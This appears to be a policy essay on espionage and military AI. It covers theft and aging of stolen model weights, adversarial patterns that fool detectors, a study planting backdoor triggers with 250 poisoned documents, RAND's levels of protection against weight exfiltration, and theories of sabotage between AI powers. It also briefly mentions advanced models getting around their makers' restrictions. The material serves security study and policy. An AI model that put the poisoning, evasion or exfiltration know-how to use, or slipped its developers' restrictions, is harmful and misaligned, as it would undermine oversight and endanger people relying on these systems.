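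From 1980 the Stasi graded many of the items it collected, and the 2.8 percent of these that received the top mark, "very valuable", account for most of the gain from its spying. For military AI, this suggests that one good training method or test report could be worth more than hundreds of gigabytes of email. The grades were imperfect, though, because some low-graded items also seem to have helped.

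East German spying worked best in industries that were already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was furthest behind, the effect was too weak to distinguish from zero. Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones, so China is much better placed to use stolen secrets than a country with no advanced AI industry.

East Germany fell further behind West Germany in computers and electronics, a fast-moving field, even though its spies targeted that industry most heavily. The draft estimates that West Germany's productivity advantage there grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989, and would have reached 562 percent without espionage.

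East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that theft partly replaced the country's own research. A state that depends on stolen AI could likewise fail to train people who can improve it. There is little sign of this in China, whose AI companies regularly publish new methods. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* warns that East Germany had a planned economy under a strict trade embargo, and that the technology of spying has changed since.

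A study of more recent thefts finds serious harm to victims but little benefit to China. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of spying on American companies, about 80 percent of them for China's benefit. Revenue and research spending at the victims fell by around 40 percent within five years, with no such fall at companies where the attempted theft failed. Over ten years, American exports in the affected industries dropped by 60 percent, but Chinese exports showed no net gain. Export figures may not capture a benefit to armed forces, which don't need to sell what they copy. The harm to victims might be smaller in AI, because the revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spent relatively little on research.

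### Is AI easier to copy than a fighter?

A frontier model is easier to copy than a fighter jet in one important way, because the stolen file is the finished product. The 50 terabytes stolen from the Pentagon described aircraft that China still had to build. A stolen trillion-weight model would be a fiftieth of that size, and the copy would work exactly like the original on suitable hardware. The thief wouldn't need special milling machines, and the weights would already contain much of what the engineers learned by trial and error.

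Gilli and Gilli wrote before large language models became important, and expected AI weapons to be hard to copy. They argued that more autonomy would make weapons more complex, so copying them would take skills in many fields and a lot of trial and error. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned that closer links with commercial technology could make military technology "lootable". Each view seems right about a different kind of system. A language model that plans strikes or finds software flaws is close to Horowitz's description. A drone swarm combines models with radios, motors, batteries and tactics, so copying it would be more like copying a fighter jet.

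Copying by distillation usually leaves a larger gap, though the gap can be negligible on a narrow task such as the Chinese military unit's summaries of software code. Across many tasks, Chinese models still trail. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best models. In July CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American frontier. The lag is shorter in some fields. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote that China could no longer be assumed to be a safe six months behind in cyber work.

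These results measure how far Chinese models trail American ones in general, so they do not show how close copying alone would bring them. They do set a rough upper limit on what China would gain by stealing the weights of the best released American model. If the best Chinese model is eight months behind, the theft would save China about eight months, plus whatever its engineers learned from studying the model. Stealing an unreleased model could save more.

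### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen copy of an AI model starts to become outdated as soon as the thief has it. METR, a Californian research group, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

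Suppose a state steals the leader's best model and never improves it. After *t* months, the leader's time horizon will be longer by a factor of

$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

After a year this comes to a factor of about 10. If the stolen model could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours, the leader's newest model would by then manage tasks of about 120 hours. The gap is much smaller in the last column of the table, which uses the slower rate from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

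| Months since the theft | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 3.6 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 | 102 times | 11 times |

The fast rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) estimated early in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

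Time horizons also leave out much of what matters in war. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the original tests because a computer can score every task, few tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes, and none involves working with or against other AI agents. A commander has limited ammunition, faces an enemy who reacts, and can't undo a strike on the wrong building. METR acknowledges these limits. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work, and that METR can't accurately measure the length of task that models complete 99 percent of the time, which would matter more to an army than the 50 percent figure.

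A stolen model that is ten times behind on this measure can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft, so it is not ten times worse as a weapon. An old hacking model can still break into an unpatched system, and an old planning tool may be good enough against a weaker neighbour. A model's age matters most against the state that made it, which will have better tools for attack and defence by then. The measure is also of little use for small drone models, which mostly go out of date because the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage.

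A capable state would improve a stolen model, for example by training it further on its own data or giving it better software tools. It might even use the model for AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because its staff used AI in their research. The models behind this speed-up were unreleased internal ones. A state that stole one of them could also use it to speed up its own research, though it would still need the computing power to train a successor. A state that stole only a released model would get the results of Anthropic's faster research but couldn't match its pace.

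### How knowledge of a model helps to fool it

A state that can't build a rival's system may still be able to defeat it. White-box access helps because an attacker who has the weights can work out which small changes to a picture will most affect the model's output. Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels by either 1 or −1, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is high enough. An attacker changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε. If the attacker knows the weights, every change can push the total down, for a combined effect of 1,000,000ε. If the attacker guesses, about half the changes push the wrong way and mostly cancel the others, leaving an effect of around 1,000ε. Knowing the weights therefore makes changes of the same size about a thousand times as effective. Real models are far more complicated, but the same principle applies.

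Physical tests show a smaller advantage. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Kevin Eykholt, Dawn Song and colleagues used full access to a detector called YOLOv2 to design printed patterns that would stop it from noticing a stop sign. In outdoor video, YOLOv2 missed a sign covered with their poster in 72.5 percent of frames. A different detector, which they hadn't used when designing the poster, missed it in 40.2 percent. In the laboratory, both detectors missed the sign in more than 85 percent of frames. Knowing the model was useful but not essential, and it seemed to matter more in difficult conditions. The second detector may also have been harder to fool in general, so inside knowledge may not explain all of the outdoor difference.

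A spy may not need to steal weights if an army builds on a public model. *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead to* (Sablak, 2025) notes that the American company Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which runs on classified systems. American commands already use it. Anyone can download Llama 3, so an enemy can look for tricks that work on it and then try them on Defense Llama. The United States can do the same with ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on an older Llama. Whether a trick still works will depend on how much the later training changed the model.

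Khlaaf and colleagues argue that relying on commercial models in this way gives enemies more routes into military systems. They also think that keeping weights secret offers little protection, because attackers can recover training data and parts of a model by asking it questions. The public evidence supports the first argument better than the second. Researchers have recovered fragments of commercial models this way, including one layer from each of two older OpenAI models in 2024, but not a complete frontier model. An enemy also usually can't send thousands of questions to a classified system.

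### Tampering through data and suppliers

Someone who knows where a model's training data comes from may be able to corrupt that data, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a hidden trigger, so that it works normally until it is given a certain phrase or picture. Attackers may need little bad data to do this. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted 250 harmful documents in the training data of language models of several sizes. This was enough to make even the largest, with 13 billion weights, produce nonsense whenever the trigger appeared. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, but needed no more bad documents. The models were small by today's standards and the effect was simple, so the experiment does not show that anyone could plant a more useful trigger in a targeting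 system.

Ordinary testing could easily miss a hidden trigger. Sablak notes that tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and an attacker would choose a trigger nobody expected. A trigger planted in a popular open-weight model could also spread. The House committees warn that a model is hard to trace once users have downloaded, adapted and renamed it. They are concerned about Chinese models in American products, but any army that uses public models has the same problem.

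A saboteur could also get in through suppliers. In 2018 a supplier brought a tool infected with the WannaCry malware into the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and the malware stopped production for several days. That looks like an accident, but a saboteur could use the same route. The hackers who stole the drone vision kit also learned who supplied its parts, which would help anyone planning such an attack. No public case shows a state corrupting a rival's military model through its data or its suppliers.

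### What happens outside the laboratory

Soldiers have fooled military AI in tests without doing any mathematics or knowing the model's weights. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. The Marines knew it had learned from people walking because they had taken part in the training. A spy could have told them this after seeing only a description of the training data.

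Test results can be just as useful to an enemy. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. An enemy that knew this could move its tanks when it snowed. Maven has probably improved since then, so an enemy would now need newer figures to exploit its weaknesses.

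Some evidence also comes from the war in Ukraine. Satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American command for the Middle East, said in 2024 that the tyres made it harder for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft. This doesn't show whether Russia had stolen anything or how many attacks the tyres prevented. Engineers can also respond to the trick quickly by adding pictures of tyre-covered bombers to the training data.

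Results from image tests are a poor guide to success in battle. Researchers usually know how far away the camera will be and what it can see. A tank is covered in mud, moves, turns and appears at many distances, while the drone may also have a heat sensor that ignores a painted pattern. And a pattern has to keep working. One that fools a detector in 72.5 percent of frames will still fail in more than a quarter of them. If each frame were independent, the detector would recognise the object at least once in ten frames about 96 percent of the time:

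$$1 - 0.725^{10} \approx 0.96.$$

Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be lower. But a drone films many frames each second, and a single glimpse may be enough to alert its pilot. A drone that steers itself, however, has to keep following its target, so even brief failures might make it miss.

Inside knowledge of a model also goes out of date, sometimes faster than a stolen copy. The copy keeps working when the original changes, but a pattern designed to fool the old version may fail against the new one. A state that finds a serious weakness has reason to save it for an important battle, because the owner can retrain the model once it understands why its drones are missing their targets. But if the state waits too long, a routine update may remove the weakness first.

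## What dangers does the race itself create?

A race in military AI creates dangers even if nobody steals anything. Armies in a hurry may test their systems less, guard them less carefully and leave more decisions to machines. There is good evidence of some of this in the United States. A state that fears losing might also sabotage or attack its rival. That danger mostly concerns superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so the evidence for it comes mainly from theory and games.

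### Less testing

An independent Pentagon office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that affected how quickly the department could deploy "the best systems". *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a letter from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, shows the testing office's civilian posts falling from 89 to 30, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. Press reports put the starting figure at 126. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

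Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. But rushed projects now get little independent scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track purchasing route. The office's staff warned that the armed forces could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires. They also reported gaps in their own knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that AI-guided drones have to survive. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undetected faults, but they did not confirm any case of this.

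The cuts applied to all weapons, and Hegseth also wanted to save money, so fear of Chinese AI can't fully explain them. His AI strategy of January 2026 connects testing to the race more directly. In it, he told the Department of War to eliminate "blockers" and listed testing and certification in the same sentence. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the sentence goes on to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the blockers. He also ordered monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy their systems, which gives managers little reason to ask for more time to test.

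The same auditors also surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and finding risks is what a careful team should do. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a model that passed its tests can start to fail when the enemy changes its camouflage. The office responsible for the 2021 principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles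 to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

Washington has since become somewhat more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security requires agencies to test and verify their AI systems, but still directs them to adopt AI faster. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their makers' restrictions. The requirement will have little effect without people to enforce it, and in October the auditors still thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

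Fear of foreign intelligence has also made test results harder to see. On 30 July 2026 the testing office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, which readers now need a military identity card to see. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The fear is reasonable, since a list of known failures would be very useful to an enemy. But publication also puts pressure on the Pentagon to fix the failures. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes two Democratic members of Congress making this point, and notes that the law requires the office to put the reports online.

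### Weaker security and fewer human decisions

Hegseth's list of blockers also includes the "authorization to operate", the security approval that a program needs before it can run on a military network. He wants offices to accept each other's approvals quickly. This saves time, but if the first office missed a flaw, the flaw spreads to every network that relies on its approval.

The strategy also opens up data. The Pentagon's AI office can order the release of any of the department's data to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose, within existing security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request must justify it within seven days. Hegseth also wants manufacturers to document their systems well enough for other companies to connect to them, which makes it easier to replace a bad component. Model builders need the data, and the Pentagon has good reason to avoid depending on one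 supplier. But these measures give foreign spies more people to recruit and more companies to hack. The stolen drone vision kit contained documentation of this kind. Nobody has publicly linked a theft to Hegseth's orders.

Competition also pushes armies to let machines make more decisions, because people decide more slowly. One of the strategy's leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Hegseth also ordered a budget review of any military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI. An officer who thinks people should do a certain job may then have to defend that choice or lose funding.

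The danger of relying on machines in this way is older than today's AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The batteries' computers had misidentified the aircraft as incoming missiles, and crews who relied heavily on automation had very little time to override them. An AI race didn't cause these accidents, but a race makes such accidents more likely if it leads armies to automate more decisions and test the machines less.

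### When delay costs more

Hegseth responds to such worries by arguing that slow purchasing also kills soldiers. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he wants the Pentagon to accept more failed projects so that troops face less danger in battle.

Whether he is right depends on the weapon. Suppose that a new system would save *L* lives a month and that proper testing would take *m* months. Suppose also that there is a probability *p* of a serious fault that the tests would catch, and that the fault would otherwise cost *C* lives. Fielding the system at once saves more lives if

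$$Lm > pC.$$

Suppose a drone guidance program would save 20 soldiers a month but needs three months of testing, so 60 more soldiers would die during the delay. If there is a 10 percent chance of a fault that would kill 300 people, testing saves 30 lives on average, and the army should skip the tests. If the fault could kill 2,000, perhaps because a whole air defence network uses the program, testing saves 200 lives on average, and the army should wait. These numbers are invented, but Hegseth's strategy has one rule for both kinds of system.

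Competition can also make weapons more reliable. Hegseth wants small teams to compete, put AI in soldiers' hands and collect their feedback "within days not years". Something like this already works in Ukraine, where companies change their drones every few weeks. When a drone loses its target, its pilot usually sees it happen and can complain or switch to another supplier. Independent tests matter most for systems that get few real trials in peacetime, such as defences against drone swarms or systems that warn of nuclear attack, because users may not otherwise discover their faults until they need them.

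An army that skips safeguards to move faster may not gain a lasting lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Its argument is about civilian rules for AI and applies less well to an army at war, because a better drone that arrives two months early saves lives during those two months, even if the enemy then copies it.

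### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The next danger is that a state tries to stop its rival's AI by force. That threat is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage will deter any bid for world domination through superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a country that controls its superintelligence can dictate to its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. They think MAIM already describes relations between the major AI powers, and they set out the following steps, from mildest to most severe.

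| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, hack their devices, watch their buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal weights, secretly spoil a training run, make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Attack a data centre or its power plant, delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, threaten targets unrelated to AI |

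They think a state would find it very hard to protect such a project. Nobody can reliably defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Sabotage could also be hard to notice, because training runs often give unpredictable results even without it.

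MAIM is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect its own destruction, but a state whose AI project fails through sabotage mainly loses the project, and it can try again. Let *V* be the value of winning, *K* the cost of the project and *q* the chance that sabotage stops it. The project is still worth attempting if

$$(1-q)V > K.$$

If winning is worth 10 times the cost of a project to build superintelligence, the project remains worth attempting unless sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. The more valuable superintelligence seems, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter an attempt. Threatening to attack other targets would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also bring the two sides closer to an ordinary war.

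Secrecy causes another problem. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend attacks that leave few traces, but deterrence works only if the other side knows to expect attacks. They therefore propose that states make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge while hiding individual attacks. A laboratory whose training run fails would have to guess whether the cause was a software bug or sabotage. It might ignore real sabotage, or it might blame a foreign power for a bug and retaliate.

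Fearon argues in the RAND collection that advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which is a reason to doubt MAIM's starting point. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival could survive losing the race and would have less reason to bomb data centres. But a frightened leader might not be willing to risk the country's survival on that argument.

Critics also doubt that states could see a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. MAIM does have one clear advantage over a treaty, since nobody has to sign it. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier model, but that is little evidence for or against the theory, because governments may not yet think superintelligence is close enough to justify an attack, and successful covert sabotage would stay secret.

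MAIM concerns superintelligence, not drones or planning software, but official language now makes the two easy to confuse. Soldier Systems (2026) carries a notice from the Pentagon's "Super Intelligence Office", which supports the Maven Smart System and wants an "SI-First" military. Maven is useful for finding targets, but it is nothing like superintelligence. A foreign analyst who took the office's name literally could report that the Pentagon was pursuing what rivals should attack under MAIM.

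### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On those assumptions, they argue, a large American project to build it would face a dilemma, because rivals might keep pace if they could spy on it and might use force if they couldn't.

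They consider three ways the United States could escape this dilemma. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States wouldn't need to race them. It might hide its progress, but the project's buildings, power supply and researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would have to be very close, and the United States would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

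Spying can help a rival keep pace, but only if the rival has enough chips to run a stolen model. It also has to keep stealing newer versions or improve the stolen one on its own, because the developers quickly improve the original. A rival short of chips could have a spy in every American laboratory and still fall behind. Spying could also make a rival less worried if it showed that the project being spied on was going badly.

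The claim that a rival might attack if spying fails combines two kinds of failure, failing to track a project's progress and failing to copy it. Spies who learn nothing can't warn their government that it is about to lose. The danger arises when a rival can see the project succeeding but can't copy it. Tighter protection of a model's weights could therefore make an attack more likely if satellites and other sources still revealed the project's progress.

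Even a frightened rival would attack only if it believed that the attack would work and that it could survive the response. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States have attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer program later sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. This history makes covert sabotage between the two seem much more plausible than an air raid.

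Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their table of payoffs has two numbers the wrong way round. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races, so that holding back would always be best, which contradicts their text. With the numbers corrected, the payoffs for one state are:

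| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better when

$$10p > p + 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

To hold back itself, a state would need to think its rival only about 11 percent likely to do the same. The figure is this low because Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, which reflects how disastrous they expect a race to be. If they valued it at only 3, the state would need to think its rival more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

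They also explain how a government might knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. By the same reasoning, China might go ahead too.

### What happened in 43 games

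*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* offers some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Three of them had run the sessions, which took almost 200 hours in all, between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chose two political actions and divided up its AI research, and it could keep some of this secret. The organisers then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

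Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 usually had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. These players knew more about AI than the public does, but few of the groups came from government, and most of the games took place in Britain, the United States or online.

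The organisers' shared impression is that the theft of weights or secret methods was among the most common events in the games. They did not measure how often it happened. They filled in a report form after only 17 games, and the form asked them to rank how prominent themes such as espionage had been. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying very advanced AI. In a few, players used nuclear weapons. The organisers almost always offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay it for safety. No team ever accepted, although many players worried about AI safety in real life.

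The design of the game encouraged some of these results. Each team had a "cyber power" score that it could use to steal research, and the rules set conditions for victory. The organisers admit that designing the game themselves pushed the stories in certain directions. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, although they later found the game's pace surprisingly accurate.

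Such games can't be used to estimate how likely a war is, because a player who bombs a data centre doesn't have to think about retaliation, allies and voters as a president would. But they are useful for finding plans that people haven't thought through. Teams often never spent a turn on security and discovered near the end that a rival had stolen years of their work. A real company could make the same mistake, since it also has to choose between protecting its models and improving them.

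### How a race could lead to war

A race could cause a war even if nobody decides to bomb a data centre. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even let a machine decide when to launch, because it fears an enemy would kill its leaders first. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of this decision, but there is a precedent for automating it in the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system that partly automated retaliation.

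A race can also leave both sides too confident. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could each enter a war expecting to win. Spying can make this worse. Suppose Chinese hackers have secretly broken into an American command system. Beijing feels safer in a confrontation because it expects it can disable the system. Washington doesn't know about the break-in, so it feels as safe as before. Each side then has reason to stand firm. If Washington finds the hackers during the crisis, it can't easily tell whether they came to collect information or to prepare an attack.

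Rendall and colleagues also see ways advanced AI could make war less likely. It might help states monitor arms agreements, or give leaders less emotional advice than a general would. They note the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived and so reduce the fear of a sudden shift in power. But these benefits depend on leaders trusting the AI, which would be hard if they suspected a foreign spy had tampered with it.

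Smaller wars offer another route. Kempkey and colleagues break the risk down into how often such wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often the fighting then escalates, and how often diplomacy fails to stop it:

$$\text{Risk} = R_{\text{wars}} \times R_{\text{involvement}} \times R_{\text{escalation}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de-escalation}}).$$

Made-up numbers can show how weaker crisis management would raise the risk of war between great powers. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. If there are 60 a year, great powers join opposite sides in 10 percent of them, and 5 percent of those start to escalate, there will be about three escalations a decade. If diplomacy stops 95 percent of these, a war between great powers breaks out about once in 67 years. If it stops only 90 percent, one breaks out about once in 33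 years. The risk would double even if AI had no effect on how often the initial conflicts started.

The true rate during the Cold War was zero, despite many proxy wars. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to direct communication between the superpowers, a shared understanding of each other's nuclear red lines, and the hours leaders had to decide. Drones and hacking tools that act in seconds could leave leaders less time, even if no one builds superintelligence.

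## How well can military AI be protected from spies, and at what cost?

Good security can keep criminals and most dishonest employees away from a valuable AI model. It is much less likely to stop a leading intelligence agency that makes stealing the model a top priority. The American companies whose models armies now use reportedly can't yet stop such an agency. Security strong enough to do so would slow their research, limit whom they can hire and make their work harder for outsiders to check.

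### What protection involves

A company that has trained a language model for a military headquarters can start by cutting the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can reach them. Most staff need only the model's answers, so they can use a program that passes on questions and answers but can't copy the weights. The company can also keep the weights on a network isolated from the internet and require two people to approve any sensitive operation.

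Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server could then read them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The company also has to vet its staff, check its suppliers' parts and software, and monitor its systems for odd behaviour, such as an account reading far more data than usual. Some of the work is physical. Anthropic announced that it would search its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

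A company needs all of these measures because a thief needs only one way in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer.

Engineers can also limit how fast data leaves the place where the weights are stored. If the file has size *S* and the hardware lets out at most *r* bytes a second, copying it over the network takes at least

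$$t = \frac{S}{r}.$$

A one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to copy at one megabyte a second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second. But a limit on the transfer rate has to leave room for honest users. A thousand people reading answers at once might need 200 kilobytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that would copy the model in about two months. Some of the specialists RAND consulted considered such a limit extremely useful, while others thought it would fail and also get in the way of legitimate work.

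Limiting how fast data can leave does little to protect a drone's vision model, because a ten-megabyte file would get out in 17 minutes even at the slower rate. The enemy may also recover the weights from a wrecked drone, and the kind of encryption Ukrainian makers use may only delay the copying. RAND designed its advice for models that take up terabytes and run in data centres, so it suits a headquarters much better than the front.

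### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts protection into five levels according to which attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, regular software updates, a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
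| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Programs that make copying hard, a programme to detect insiders, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, confidential computing, limits on output, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

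Extra layers of security help a great deal if they fail independently. An attacker with a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer would beat two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. In practice, a bribed administrator or a flaw in a widely used chip might let an attacker through several layers at once.

The levels rest on expert judgement, since nobody can test them against a real intelligence agency's best effort. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, who mostly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

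They did agree that states are far more dangerous than amateurs. In one example, RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using a flaw in a model's supporting software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

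### What has been updated since

Work on level 5 has moved from a list of measures to a draft standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They drew on engineers from the companies and on government security specialists. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

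Their draft puts the weights in "enclaves", small isolated areas inside a network that is cut off from the outside. Only approved code runs in an enclave. Each enclave stays in one building, and staff carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. These restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The chips also aren't ready. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection. Since chipmakers need years to change a design, companies have to ask for better security long before they need it.

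Thiergart and colleagues admit that they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also have no reliable way to detect data that a skilled enemy has poisoned. Their standard would isolate outside data until software and people had checked it, but poisoned data that was disguised well enough could pass both checks.

RAND's 2024 work covered only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the methods and know-how behind a model. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods would be like getting nearly three times as many chips.

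Methods are harder to guard than weights because a spy can learn a method from a few lines of code, a conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, so that each researcher learns only what their own work requires. At the top two levels, a company might also have to restrict travel, remote work and ordinary communication between colleagues.

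### How secure are the leading companies?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or slightly below level 3, citing two people familiar with the security assessments (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3. Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*).

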